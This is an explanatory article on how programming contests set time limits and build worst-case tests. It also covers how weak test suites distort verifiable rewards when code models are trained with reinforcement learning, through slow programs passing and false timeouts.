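# Time limits and efficiency tests in judging code, from programming contests to reinforcement learning

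## Time limits, test sizes and the two errors a test suite can make

In competitive programming, people solve small, exactly stated computing problems against the clock, and a machine marks the answers. Such contests began in the 1970s. According to *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022), the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) attracts almost 60,000 university students a year, and the website Codeforces, which holds a contest every week, has more than 500,000 active users. A contestant submits a program, and a server runs it on tests that the contestant has not seen. To pass, the program must print the right answer on every test and finish each test within a time limit, often a couple of seconds.

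Developers of language models use thousands of these contest problems to measure how well a model writes code and to train it, because the model's programs can also be graded automatically. Their copies of the problems are often incomplete, because problem statements and short tests are easy to collect, but the longest tests, which catch the most slow programs, tend to remain on the contest's own servers. The developers' machines also differ from the ones for which the judges chose the time limit.

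### From statement to verdict

Li and colleagues reprint Backspace, a Codeforces problem of medium difficulty. It gives two strings, s and t. You type s letter by letter, but in place of any letter you may press Backspace, which deletes the last letter not already deleted. The program must decide whether you can end up with t. Each string has at most 100,000 letters, all the strings in one test file together have at most 200,000, and the time limit is 2 seconds. The longest string in the problem statement's four worked examples has six letters.

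The obvious program tries every way of swapping letters for backspaces. Six letters allow 2^6 = 64 ways, so it answers all four examples correctly and immediately. A string of 100,000 letters allows 2^100,000 ways, so the program would never finish in practice. A better program passes over each string once, comparing the two from their last letters backwards. When the letters match, it steps back one place in both strings. When they differ, it skips two letters of s, the one that Backspace replaces and the one that Backspace deletes.

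Both programs are mathematically correct, but only the more efficient one solves the problem as set, because a solution must handle any input the statement allows, including strings of 100,000 letters. In this sense, efficiency is part of correctness. Mareš (2011) writes in *Fairness of Time Constraints* that the purpose of the time limit is to distinguish correct solutions of different efficiency. The limit also protects the server from programs that never stop.

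The server reports one verdict for each submission. Accepted means that the program passed every test. Wrong Answer means that it finished in time with incorrect output, and Run Time Error means that it crashed. Most judges also have a verdict for using too much memory. Time Limit Exceeded (TLE) means that the server stopped the program because it ran past the limit. The limit applies to each test separately, so one slow test is enough for a TLE. Kattis' *List of possible judgements* (2023), the help page of a widely used judging site, gives an example with a 2-second limit. A program that takes 1.94, 1.28 and 1.74 seconds on three tests is safe, but one that takes 0.01, 2.04 and 0.74 seconds gets TLE.

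A TLE verdict shows only that a program exceeded the time limit. Kattis cannot distinguish an infinite loop from a program that was slightly too slow, and it does not check the output of a program it has stopped, so the answers may also have been wrong. ICPC (2024) warned contestants at its world finals that a program with two faults could receive the verdict for either one.

### Growth rates

The size of the tests determines which algorithms can finish within the time limit. People usually estimate this by counting an algorithm's steps as a function of the input size n. Sorting a list takes roughly n log n steps, comparing every pair of items about n², looking at every triple about n³, and trying every subset about 2^n. The USACO Guide, a training site for the USA Computing Olympiad, suggests 10^8 simple steps a second as a conservative figure for a grading server. The table uses that figure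 and base-2 logarithms.

| Steps | n = 20 | n = 100 | n = 2,000 | n = 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n log n | 86 steps, 0.0000009 s | 664 steps, 0.000007 s | 22,000 steps, 0.0002 s | 3.5 million steps, 0.035 s |
| n² | 400 steps, 0.000004 s | 10,000 steps, 0.0001 s | 4 million steps, 0.04 s | 4 × 10^10 steps, 400 s |
| n³ | 8,000 steps, 0.00008 s | 1 million steps, 0.01 s | 8 × 10^9 steps, 80 s | 8 × 10^15 steps, 8 × 10^7 s (2.5 years) |
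| 2^n | 1 million steps, 0.01 s | 1.3 × 10^30 steps, 1.3 × 10^22 s | about 10^602 steps, 10^594 s | about 10^60,206 steps, 10^60,198 s |

At n = 20 every program in the table finishes within a hundredth of a second, so no sensible time limit could separate them. At n = 200,000 only the n log n program finishes within a few seconds. A test suite that stops between these sizes can mislead. For example, one that stops at n = 2,000 looks demanding because it rejects the n³ program, but the n² program still passes well within the time limit.

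The rule of thumb is rough. The USACO Guide estimates that a server may run 5 × 10^8 steps a second if the code is well written, which would cut the 400 seconds to 80 but change no verdict. Contestants rely on this and use the table in reverse. When a problem statement gives a bound of 200,000, they infer that the judges probably want n log n or better.

A maximum-size test, with an input as large as the problem statement allows, can still miss a slow program. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find faults in contest programs, and it found one in a submission that had earned full marks on the official tests of a 2026 USACO contest. The program sorted cows into groups with identical strategies and then, for each group of c cows, ran an unnecessary loop of c² steps. The model built a legal input that put all 200,000 cows in one group. The loop then needed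 4 × 10^10 steps, as in the last column of the table, and the program ran out of time. If the same cows had been split into a thousand equal groups, the loops would have taken 4 × 10^7 steps in total, or 0.4 seconds. A worst-case test is one whose structure makes a particular algorithm do the most work possible for an input of that size, and here the test had to be both maximum-size and worst-case.

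### CPU time and wall-clock time

A two-second limit can refer to wall-clock time or CPU time. Wall-clock time is the time that passes between the program's start and its end, including any time it spends waiting while the machine does something else. CPU time is the time that processor cores spend running the program, added up over all cores. A program that keeps four cores busy for one second uses one second of wall-clock time and four of CPU time. A program that needs one second of computing but shares its core equally with two others takes about three seconds of wall-clock time and still uses only one of CPU time.

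Contest judges mostly limit CPU time, so that a submission does not fail just because the server was busy. Kattis does this, and notes that contestants gain nothing by splitting the work into threads, since the program reaches the limit sooner. But a program that sleeps or hangs uses almost no CPU time and could run forever, so judges need a wall-clock limit too. Dietrich and Kostka (2025), in *Virtual Time Measurement in Programming Contests*, make this point even about the Polish Olympiad's system, which counts a program's instructions instead of its seconds.

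A program's CPU time also varies. A slower processor or a smaller cache (the fast memory next to the processor) increases it, and other programs on the same machine can increase it by competing for that cache.

### The same tests as a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it make attempts, scoring them, and adjusting the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) the score comes from a mechanical check. For code the standard recipe, as Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, describe it, is to have the model write a program, run that program on hidden tests, and reward it if it passes. The running takes place in a sandbox, an isolated environment that times untrusted programs and stops them. A program that passes every test gets reward 1 and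 any other program gets 0. A common training method is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It samples several programs for the same problem and computes an advantage for each:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and programs with a negative one less likely. Nous Research's *NousCoder-14B* is a typical case: a model trained with variants of GRPO on 24,000 contest problems, in groups of eight. Its reward was 1 for passing all tests and −1 for a wrong answer or for exceeding 15 seconds or 4 gigabytes of memory on any of them. (Using −1 in place of 0 for a failure makes no difference to the advantage, since the subtraction and the division cancel it.)

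The reward defines a correct program only by the tests and the time limit, so weak tests can lead training to favor slow programs. Suppose that a group of eight contains two fast correct programs, two that give right answers but use an n² algorithm where the problem requires n log n, and four that are wrong. With large tests, only the two fast programs earn reward. The mean is 0.25, the standard deviation is 0.43, and the advantage is +1.73 for the fast programs and −0.58 for the other six. Without the large tests, four programs pass, the mean is 0.5, and all four get an advantage of +1. Training now encourages the slow programs, which it previously discouraged, as much as the fast ones. If all eight programs give right answers but most are slow, they all pass without the large tests, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

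### Slow positives and false timeouts

Li and colleagues call the n² programs in that example slow positives, meaning programs that give right answers and pass the available tests but use too slow an algorithm. They found many in the datasets they audited. The opposite error is a false timeout, where the judge rejects a correct and fast enough program for time because of the machine, its load or a badly set limit. Slow positives lower a test suite's precision, which is the share of accepted programs that are correct and fast enough, while false timeouts lower its recall, which is the share of correct and fast enough programs that it accepts.

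The two errors also behave differently in training. A suite without large tests accepts the same slow program every time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) makes this argument about wrong programs that pass weak tests. The error is persistent, specific to the problem, and always rewards bad code, so it does not average out. A false timeout caused by a busy machine is closer to ordinary noise because it may not happen on the next run, but one caused by a limit set too low for the machine will recur as reliably as the acceptance of a slow program.

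Whether a tighter time limit can remove slow positives without rejecting good programs depends on how much longer the slow algorithm takes than the good one on the tests. Suppose the good algorithm takes time a on the hardest test and the slow one takes time b. If running times were fixed, any limit between a and b would separate them. In practice, running times vary with the processor, the programming language and the programmer's care. If these factors together can multiply or divide any running time by up to k, the limit must be above ka to accept all the good programs and below b/k to reject all the slow ones. Such a limit exists only if b/a is greater than k².

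For n² against n log n, the ratio b/a is n/log n, which is 15 at n = 100, about 180 at n = 2,000 and about 11,000 at n = 200,000. If k is 10, no limit works at n = 100. At n = 200,000, a limit of 2 seconds is more than fifty times the good algorithm's running time and a two-hundredth of the slow one's, so both verdicts would be the same on a machine three times slower than expected.

A test with n = 2,000 is inadequate despite its passable-looking ratio, because the running times are so short. The n² program takes 0.04 seconds, so a limit must be below that to catch it. Merry and Hultquist (2011), in *Measuring the Startup Time of a Java Virtual Machine*, found that a Java program took about 0.07 seconds just to start. Unless the judge subtracts that time, as theirs did, such a limit rejects every Java program, good or bad. Training data can have similarly short running times. Chambon and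 colleagues trained on a set of contest problems whose original tests took 0.088 seconds on average, and they note that disturbances of some tens of milliseconds can then decide the outcome.

Some pairs of algorithms have similar running times even on the largest tests. At n = 200,000, an algorithm with n steps beats one with n log n by a factor of less than 18, and careful coding can offset much of that. dvdg6566, a contestant and problem-setter who writes on Codeforces, describes meeting this problem in both roles. As a setter, he had an intended solution (the algorithm the judges want to accept) with n steps, and it was hard to distinguish from well-tuned n log n programs. As a contestant at the IOI in 2020, he removed a logarithmic factor from his program and got TLE, then rewrote the recursion as a loop and got TLE again. His program was accepted only after he replaced a standard library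 queue with a plain array, and the points decided the colour of his medal. The algorithm had not changed between the last rejection and the acceptance, so whether the two rejections were false timeouts depends on what the judges meant to require.

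## How contest judges choose a time limit

To set a time limit, judges write several programs for their problem, some that should pass and some that should be too slow. They run them all on the tests and put the limit between the running times of the two groups. *Guidelines for Producing a Programming Contest Problem Set* (Verhoeff, Furon and colleagues, 2026) describes this procedure for ICPC contests. Verhoeff wrote the first edition in 1988, and the June 2026 revision contains the current rules.

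### The ICPC procedure

The problem's author first writes a working solution, roughly like the intended one. This should take no more than a few hours, and it gives a first idea of the running time. Other judges then write their own solutions. The author may have a summary of the problem's difficulties, including how efficient a solution has to be, but withholds it at first so that the other judges work independently. A colleague who knows only what the contestants will know may find a different algorithm, and the judges can then decide before the contest whether to accept it.

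The guidelines group the contest languages into three families: C and C++, Java and Kotlin, and Python 3. For each problem, the judges need solutions from at least two of these families that finish within the limits.

The judges also write programs that they want to reject. If they intend to rule out a straightforward method with n³ steps because one with n steps exists, they must also implement the n³ method as efficiently as they can and make sure it still fails. Verhoeff and colleagues warn that judges may be surprised by how good such unintended solutions turn out to be. The judges optimize these programs because they are trying to predict the fastest brute-force program that any contestant will submit. A careless version that takes 5 seconds is a poor guide if a careful contestant can make the same algorithm finish in 1.5.

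The technical team then runs all the reference solutions in the contest environment and reports two times. The first, which can be called T_ac, is the time that the slowest intended solution takes on its slowest test. The second, T_tle, belongs to the fastest of the too-slow references. It too comes from that program's slowest test, because an intended solution has to survive every test while a too-slow one needs to fail only one. If T(p, x) is the time that program p takes on test x, then:

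T_ac = the largest T(p, x) over all intended solutions p and all tests x

T_tle = the smallest, over all too-slow references q, of the largest T(q, x) over all tests x

The judges set the limit between T_ac and T_tle. Each number depends on a single program and a single test. Another intended solution can only raise T_ac, and another too-slow reference can only lower T_tle, so more reference solutions can only narrow the gap. The judges need harder tests to widen it.

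The same limit normally applies to every test of a problem. ICPC (2025) gave teams at its world finals one limit per problem, in seconds per test run. CERC's *General rules*, for the Central European regional contest, also set one limit for all tests of a problem. A program can therefore waste a lot of time on small tests without penalty.

The too-slow references stay in the problem's files after the judges set the time limit. An exhaustive program is often simple enough to trust, so judges can also compare its answers with those of the intended solution on the tests it finishes.

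### Multipliers and margins

The guidelines do not say where between the two times the limit should lie. A more exact rule comes from the problem package format, a standard folder layout in which judges hand over a problem's statement, tests, settings and reference solutions to a judging system. One subfolder holds the programs that must pass and another holds those that must be too slow. In the newer version of the format, which Kattis' *Problem Package Format* (2023) sets out as a draft, the limit must satisfy two conditions:

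2.0 × T_ac ≤ limit

1.5 × limit ≤ T_tle

By default, the limit is the smallest whole number of seconds that satisfies both conditions. If no such number exists, the package is in error. Judges can change the multiplier, the margin and the one-second rounding step. They can also set the limit themselves, but it must still satisfy both conditions.

In an invented problem, the slowest intended solution takes 0.9 seconds and the fastest too-slow reference takes 5.4. Doubling 0.9 gives 1.8, which rounds up to a limit of 2 seconds. The limit is valid because one and a half times 2 is 3, well below 5.4. A contestant's version of the intended algorithm can take 2.2 times as long as the judges' slowest version and still pass. A brute-force program would have to run 2.7 times as fast as the judges' fastest one to be accepted.

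A judge who wanted to guard equally against both errors would set the limit at the geometric midpoint, √(0.9 × 5.4), or about 2.2 seconds, which is a factor of about 2.4 from each time. The ordinary midpoint, 3.15 seconds, is 3.5 times the first time but only a factor of 1.7 below the second. The geometric midpoint is better because a slower machine or a clumsier programmer tends to multiply a running time rather than add a fixed amount to it. On this problem, the default rule gives a limit close to the geometric midpoint. A uniform limit, such as the 15 seconds in Nous Research's training run, is set without using either measurement and would accept the 5.4-second program.

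Before rounding, the two conditions together require T_tle to be at least 3 times T_ac. The legacy edition of Kattis' *Problem Package Format* lists larger defaults, a time multiplier of 5 and a safety margin of 2, but no formula. If these work like the newer pair, the too-slow reference must take at least 10 times as long as the slowest intended solution. The invented problem would then get a limit of 5 seconds (4.5 rounded up), and its too-slow reference would have to take at least 10 seconds. It takes only 5.4 seconds and would fail the check, so the judges would need larger tests or a smaller multiplier.

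Kattis' *Changelog* (2025) lists the change to the multipliers under version 2025-09. But ICPC's *Problem Package Format Specification* advises problem writers for official contests to assume only an ICPC subset of the legacy version unless they have talked to their technical staff, and the 2026 guidelines still link to that subset. Judges at these contests therefore cannot count on the newer formula.

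Rounding to whole seconds matters most when the programs are fast. If the slowest intended solution takes 0.03 seconds, the limit rounds up from 0.06 seconds to 1, and the too-slow reference must take at least 1.5 seconds, 50 times as long as the intended solution. A problem whose largest tests have n = 2,000, where an n² program takes 0.04 seconds, would rightly fail this check. Rounding can also produce an error when a good limit exists. If the slowest intended solution takes 1.1 seconds and the too-slow reference takes 4, the limit rounds up from 2.2 to 3, and 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 is more than 4. Rounding up to the next half second solves this, because the limit is then 2.5 and the too-slow reference has to take only 3.75 seconds.

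If the judges supply no reference program that is too slow, however, the tests go unchecked. Kattis then treats T_tle as infinite, so the second condition always holds. The legacy version also requires at least one accepted program but no slow one. A package with only tiny tests and one fast solution therefore gets a valid limit of 1 second, which almost no program would exceed on those tests.

Kattis recommends multipliers over fixed limits because they are more future-proof. If the machines change, the judging system can rerun the reference solutions and compute a new limit, whereas a fixed number of seconds goes out of date. Codeforces, for instance, doubles the measured times on problems whose packages nobody has updated since a server upgrade. Someone who copies a problem from a contest website usually gets only the final time limit, and can't recalculate it for another machine without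 the reference solutions.

### Strict and lenient limits

Many setters base the time limit only on the intended solution. In a Codeforces discussion of how setters choose limits, started by w0rth_it, one user recommends at least twice the running time of the author's solution. Another suggests about three times that of a reasonably well-optimized solution, or less if the setter wants to reject slower ones. The *Contest Rules* (2025) of the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the main contest for school students, similarly state that limits will generally be generous, for example double what the expected solution needs.

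These factors are close to the 2.0 in the newer package format, but they leave out its second condition. A limit of two or three times the intended solution's running time is safe only if the slow algorithms take much longer than that, and the setter has to write one to find out.

The argument for a strict limit is that a slow algorithm may pass if given a little extra time. A user in the same discussion says there is "a lot" of difference between 1 second and 2, because doubling the ideal limit could let a program with n²/16 steps pass where the intended solution has about n√n. At n = 100,000, the slow program has 6.25 × 10^8 steps and the intended one 3.2 × 10^7. The slow program takes about 20 times as many steps, but a simple loop over an array takes much less time per step than most n√n algorithms do, so the difference in running time may be small.

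The argument for lenient time limits comes from contestants whose programs were rejected despite using the right algorithm. vok8 (2021), in *Non-deterministic Difference in Run-Time & A Suggestion to Problem Setters*, describes a program with the same complexity as the official solution. During the contest it passed the preliminary tests in 1,940 milliseconds, against a limit of 2 seconds, but in the final testing it exceeded the limit on one of those same tests. vok8 then resubmitted the same code, and it passed in 1,965 milliseconds. This is one contestant's account of one program, but the contestant could have avoided the rejection only by writing faster code than the problem was meant to require. Under the IOI rules, a re-evaluation may change the score of a program that runs very close to the limit, and contestants cannot appeal against the change.

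Both sides are right, because they are mostly talking about different problems. When the slow algorithm takes much longer than the intended one, a judge can double the limit without accepting any slow program. Keeping slow programs out therefore has a downside only when the two running times are close.

It is hard to guess how close they are from the algorithms alone. One user in w0rth_it's discussion says that an experienced setter can estimate the limit just from knowing the solution. Another replies with a Romanian selection problem with n up to 100,000, where a solution using treaps earned just 20 points, even though these search trees take only about log n steps per operation.

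The problem setter dario2994, who has written full contests for AtCoder and Codeforces, first writes an optimal solution and, where appropriate, a naive one. The next step is to check that the time limit and input bounds are reasonable, and only then does dario2994 write the generator for hard tests. Since T_ac and T_tle both come from the slowest test, a limit set before the hard tests exist is provisional, and the setter has to measure again afterwards.

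### When the gap closes

Judges have very little room to set a time limit between an intended solution that takes n log n steps and a slower one that takes n log² n. The slower one takes log n times as many steps, or about 18 times as many at n = 200,000. At 10^8 steps a second, the two programs take 0.035 and 0.62 seconds. The newer Kattis rule sets a limit of 1 second and then reports an error, because the slow program does not reach 1.5 seconds.

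The usual remedy is to raise n, as a user in w0rth_it's discussion recommends for this pair. At n = 2 million the programs take 0.42 and 8.8 seconds, so a limit of 1 second separates them easily. The ratio between their times has grown only from 18 to 21, but raising n worked because it made both times long enough to measure and to round.

It works less well if the two algorithms' steps take different amounts of time. Suppose each step of the n log n algorithm takes five times as long as assumed, because the algorithm jumps around in memory, and a contestant has tuned the other algorithm so that its steps take half as long. At n = 2 million, the n log n algorithm then takes 2.1 seconds and the other takes 4.4, a ratio of 2.1. For the ratio to reach the 3 that the newer format requires, n would have to be about a billion.

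Larger inputs also take longer to read, and every program has to read them. UC Riverside's *Guidelines of the Online Judge System*, written for a university course, notes that reading input can take up most of a program's running time. If reading adds one second to both programs in the example, the ratio falls from 2.1 to 1.7. Changing n late in the preparation also takes a lot of work, as dario2994 points out, because much of the other work depends on the bounds in the statement.

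A longer time limit helps when the old one was too close to the intended solution's running time and could be raised without accepting solutions that are too slow. Otherwise, fewer good solutions time out but more slow ones pass, because changing the limit does not widen the gap between their running times.

The judges can also decide to accept both algorithms. In the package format they would move the n log² n program to the folder of accepted solutions, where it now determines T_ac, and the next slower method, perhaps one with n² steps, determines T_tle. The gap becomes wide again, but the problem becomes easier. Contests with partial scores can accept slower algorithms for some of the points. UC Riverside gives each problem 10 to 20 tests with separate points, so an algorithm that can handle only the small inputs still earns something. Some problems are unsuitable, which is one reason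 Verhoeff and colleagues tell chief judges to prepare several more than they intend to use.

Allowing several programming languages can make it impossible to separate two algorithms with a single time limit, even if their running times differ widely in any one language. In the earlier example, the intended solution takes n√n steps and the brute-force one takes n²/16. At n = 100,000 and 10^8 steps a second, they take 0.32 and 6.25 seconds in C++, so a limit of 1.4 seconds leaves a factor of more than 4 on each side. If Python takes 40 times as long as C++, the intended solution needs 12.6 seconds in Python, twice as long as the brute-force program in C++, so any single limit that accepts the first also accepts the second. Raising n tenfold makes the intended solution in Python faster than brute force in C++, but they then take roughly 400 and 625 seconds, which is too long for a contest.

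### One limit or several

Judges can avoid this conflict by giving each language its own limit, as the Latin American regional contest did in 2023. The judges solved every problem in at least two of the three language families and calculated the limits from the running times (ICPC Latin American Regional, *Testing Environment and Submission System*, 2023). *Time Limits for the Warmup Session* (ICPC Latin American Regional, 2023) lists the results for three practice problems. One of them, Invested Money, had also appeared in the warmup for the previous regional, held that March (ICPC Latin American Regional, *Time Limits for the Warmup Session*, 2023). The Brazilian Computer Society (SBC) also published separate limits for Brazil's national round, which it runs (SBC, 2022; SBC, 2024). In 2024 the Latin American regional changed to a single limit, and its warmup included Daily Trips, a problem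 from the year before (ICPC Latin American Regional, *Time Limits for the Warmup Session*, 2024).

| Problem and contest | C/C++ | Java/Kotlin | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invested Money, Latin America, March 2023 | 0.1 s | 0.2 s | 0.5 s |
| Invested Money, Latin America, October 2023 | 0.1 s | 0.3 s | 0.7 s |
| Daily Trips, Latin America, October 2023 | 0.1 s | 0.5 s | 0.3 s |
| Daily Trips, Latin America, November 2024 | 0.5 s | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
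| Italian Calzone & Pasta Corner, Latin America, October 2023 | 4.0 s | 7.0 s | 4.0 s |
| Problem K, Brazil, October 2022 | 18.0 s | 19.0 s | 18.0 s |
| Problem L, Brazil, October 2022 | 0.3 s | 2.5 s | 0.3 s |
| Problem L, Brazil, August 2024 | 0.1 s | 1.0 s | 0.1 s |

Separate time limits for each language let judges keep the C++ limit short while giving slower languages the time they need. But the judges then have to calculate each limit separately, using intended and too-slow programs in every language. A user in w0rth_it's discussion says considering only C and C++ is far more convenient because a setter already has to write so many right and wrong solutions.

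The Brazilian limits suggest that judges do not always do this work. Python had the same limit as C++ on 12 of the 14 problems in 2022 and on all 12 in 2024. Python usually runs much slower than C++, so the most likely explanation is that the judges had no Python solution to time and copied the C++ limit.

Some contestants also object on principle to separate limits for each language. In a Codeforces discussion under a post by PeruvianCartel, a user asked for something like 1 second for C and C++ and 2 seconds for Python and Java. The request scored −49, and one reply called the idea unfair because anyone can learn C++. A practical objection is that contestants can get a slow algorithm accepted by using a language whose limit is raised by more than its real slowdown.

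A fixed multiplier for each language is less work. UC Riverside's course runs on Codeforces, which automatically extends the limits for some languages, so the instructors need to measure only C++. They guarantee that a reasonable algorithm will pass in C++ but make no guarantee for other languages. The table shows why that would be hard to do. In Brazil in 2022, the Java limit was 1.06 times the C++ limit on problem K and 8.3 times on problem L. A multiplier of 2 would have given Java programs 0.6 seconds on problem L, where the judges allowed 2.5. A multiplier of 8.3 would have given them about 150 seconds on problem K. Adding a fixed start-up time does not help either, since the judges added 1 second to the 18-second C++ limit on problem K and 2.2 seconds to the 0.3-second limit on problem L.

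A single limit is the simplest rule for everyone. ICPC Latin American Regional's *Time Limits for the Contest Session* (2024) lists a limit of 0.5 seconds for 9 of the 12 problems in the contest proper. But a single limit makes it harder for judges to reject slow C++ programs. On Daily Trips, the limit for C++ programs was five times as long in 2024 as in 2023. ICPC Latin American Regional's *Testing Environment and Submission System* (2024) also repeats the previous year's warning that Python solutions may not be able to meet the limits on some problems.

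The ICPC rule on two language families is a compromise between these positions. C and C++ count as one family, so the rule ensures that a solution in at least one of Java, Kotlin or Python fits within the limit of every problem, but not necessarily in all three. Verhoeff and colleagues state that there is no guarantee for every language. The *Judging Notes* for a Japanese regional also guarantee two families out of three. Judges there run Python programs with PyPy, which translates a program into machine code while it runs and is often several times faster than the standard interpreter. The IOI avoids the question by accepting only C++.

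A TLE can be a legitimate verdict under contest rules for a Python program that uses the intended algorithm, because the judges never guaranteed that Python would be fast enough. Whether a developer training a model on the same problem should count the verdict as a false timeout depends on whether the reward is for choosing the right algorithm or for passing the contest.

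## How tests are built so that slow algorithms run out of time

Many algorithms are slow only on certain kinds of input, such as the single group of 200,000 cows that slowed the USACO program. Judges find these inputs by working out how many steps an algorithm takes, and they check them by running programs they know to be slow.

He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HardTestGen*, use a tree to show why a large input alone is not enough to make a slow program run out of time. Each node except the root is linked to one parent, and each link has a length. The program must add up the distances from all n nodes to the root. A naive program walks up to the root from each node in turn. A better one works down from the root and gets each node's distance by adding one length to its parent's distance, which takes about n steps on any tree.

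The naive program takes as many steps as the sum of the nodes' depths, where a node's depth is the number of links between it and the root. The table gives this sum for n = 100,000, again assuming a speed of 10^8 steps a second.

| How the generator makes the tree | Average depth | Naive program's steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star: every node hangs from the root | 1 | 10^5 | 0.001 s |
| Each new node picks any earlier node as its parent | 11 | 1.1 × 10^6 | 0.01 s |
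| Every labelled tree is equally likely | about 400 | 4 × 10^7 | 0.4 s |
| Each new node picks one of the ten nodes before it | about 9,000 | 9 × 10^8 | 9 s |
| Chain: each node hangs from the one before it | 50,000 | 5 × 10^9 | 50 s |

The second row is a random recursive tree, which the simplest kind of random generator produces. Devroye, Fawzi and Fraiman (2012), in *Depth properties of scaled attachment random recursive trees*, proved that depth in such trees grows as log n. This result depends on the generator, although He and colleagues cite it for randomly generated trees in general. *A random walk among random graphs* (2024) shows that if every tree on the labels 1 to n is equally likely, a typical node has a depth of order √n. Addario-Berry and Donderwinkel (2022), in *Random trees have height O(√n)*, proved that in a broad class of random trees the expected depth of the deepest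 node is also at most of order √n.

With 100,000 nodes and a 2-second limit, the naive program passes on both kinds of random tree. With a million nodes, it would take 0.13 seconds on the recursive tree and 12.5 seconds on the uniformly drawn one, so whether it passed would depend on how the generator picks parents. On a chain, the program exceeds the limit at either size.

Some slow programs time out on any large input, but others time out only on inputs with a particular structure. He and colleagues describe an AtCoder problem that asks for the sum of the products of all pairs in a list of up to 200,000 numbers. A model's program used two nested loops, which take about 2 × 10^10 steps at the maximum length whatever the numbers are, so long random lists were enough to reject it. In another AtCoder problem, you walk to the right along a row of 100,000 squares for as long as the next square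 is no higher, and the program must find the longest possible walk. A model's program tried every starting square. With random heights, each walk ends after an average of 1.7 comparisons, so the program ran in roughly linear time and passed. When the heights decreased all the way along the row, it needed 5 × 10^9 comparisons and timed out.

### Finding the worst shape

A judge first lists the slow algorithms that contestants are likely to try. For each one, the judge finds the shape of input that slows it down most and writes a generator that produces this shape at the maximum size. The judge then runs the reference solutions to confirm that the slow one fails and the intended ones pass. The table shows some common shapes, each with 100,000 nodes, values or letters.

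| Input | Slow program | Steps on this input | Steps on a random input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | For each node, looks at all of its parent's links | 10^10 | 4 × 10^5 |
| Equal values | Sorts by splitting the list around one value, with all equal values going to the same side | 5 × 10^9 | 2 × 10^6 |
| A text of a's, and a search word of 49,999 a's and a final b | Compares the word with the text letter by letter at every position | 2.5 × 10^9 | 5 × 10^4 |
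| Primes near 10^9 | Tests each number for divisors up to its square root, stopping at the first | 3 × 10^9 | 2 × 10^8 |

The star is the easiest tree for the program that walks to the root, but the hardest for the program in the first row. Two programs for the same task can also have different hardest inputs. Euclid's algorithm, which finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeatedly taking remainders, is slowest on consecutive Fibonacci numbers, which He and colleagues' method generated as a test. But even the largest such pair below 10^9 takes only about 40 divisions, so the test barely slows the program. A cruder program that repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger also needs only about 40 steps on that pair, but it needs a billion on 10^9 and 1.

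A small input can take a program longer to process than a much larger one. Suppose a program counts the routes through a graph by following each one. If the graph has 40 nodes, each with a one-way link to every later node, a route from the first to the last can visit or skip each of the 38 nodes between them. That gives 2^38 routes, or about 270 billion, in a graph with only 780 links. A much larger graph with few links per node may have only a handful of routes.

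The first test a judge thinks of may also catch only the least efficient version of a slow algorithm. He and colleagues give the example of a problem in which a program must keep deleting pairs of identical neighbouring letters until none are left. A string such as aabbcc, continued to 100,000 letters, slows down a program that rebuilds the string after every deletion. But a program that deletes every pair it finds in one pass finishes almost immediately. To slow down the second program, the second half of the string must mirror the first, as in abcabccbacba. Each pass then finds only the pair in the middle, so the program makes 50,000 passes and takes about 2.5 × 10^9 steps, while the intended solution reads the string once.

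Extreme inputs must also follow the rules in the problem statement. Verhoeff and colleagues tell judges to check their test files with a separate validation program, because contestants may assume that the input follows those rules. For example, the popular large prime 10^9 + 7 is too large for a problem that caps values at 10^9, where the largest prime allowed is 999,999,937.

### Many cases in one file

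Many problems put several independent cases in one test file, and the time limit applies to the whole file. The problem statement therefore usually bounds the total size of the cases as well as the size of each one. Without a bound on the total, a file could hold 1,000 cases of size 100,000, and an intended solution that takes n log n steps would need 17 seconds instead of the 0.017 seconds it needs for one case.

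Judges need at least two kinds of file for such a problem. One uses the whole allowance on one or two huge cases, to catch algorithms whose steps grow too fast with n. Another contains as many tiny cases as possible, to catch programs that do a fixed amount of work per case, such as clearing an array of 100,000 entries. In Backspace, the strings in a file have at most 200,000 letters in total, so a file can hold 100,000 cases of two one-letter strings each. A program that clears the array for each case would clear 10^10 entries, although it would handle one large case easily.

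A file with random case sizes can miss both kinds of program. The instructions He and colleagues give for writing random generators include an example with up to 1,000 cases, each of size at most 100,000, and a total size of at most 200,000. The generator picks the number of cases at random, then the total, and then splits the total at random. A typical draw might be 500 cases with a total of 100,000. An n² program takes about 4 × 10^7 steps on that file, or 0.4 seconds, but 2 × 10^10 steps, or 200 seconds, on two cases of size 100,000. He and colleagues run each random generator 20 times, and the smallest number of cases in 20 draws is about 50 on average. An n² program would take only about 4 seconds on a file with 50 cases, and a well-written one could finish within a 2-second limit.

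### Asking a language model for the tests

HardTests is a dataset of tests that He and colleagues built for 26,600 contest problems using the language model GPT-4o. For each problem, the model writes a few small inputs and a program that generates random ones. If the problem has distinct kinds of answer, such as yes and no, the model writes one such program for each kind.

A further step targets slow and otherwise flawed programs. The model describes several programs that use brute force or a simple classic algorithm and ignore some of the problem's limits. It then describes situations in which these programs would give wrong answers or run out of time, and writes a generator for each situation. He and colleagues run each generator ten times. For the walk along the squares, the model wrote one generator for decreasing heights, one for increasing heights, and one for heights that alternate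 between high and low. Only the decreasing heights made the slow program take quadratic time. In He and colleagues' measurements, adding these tests mostly raised precision and barely lowered recall.

In *Klear-CodeTest*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2025) ask a model more directly for inputs that make brute force time out. They give it an accepted solution and tell it to estimate that solution's complexity, list brute-force algorithms that would be too slow, and build inputs that push those algorithms to their limits. They request 80 inputs this way in one prompt, and in a second they request 20 that lie strictly at the boundaries of what the problem statement allows, such as a chain at the maximum n.

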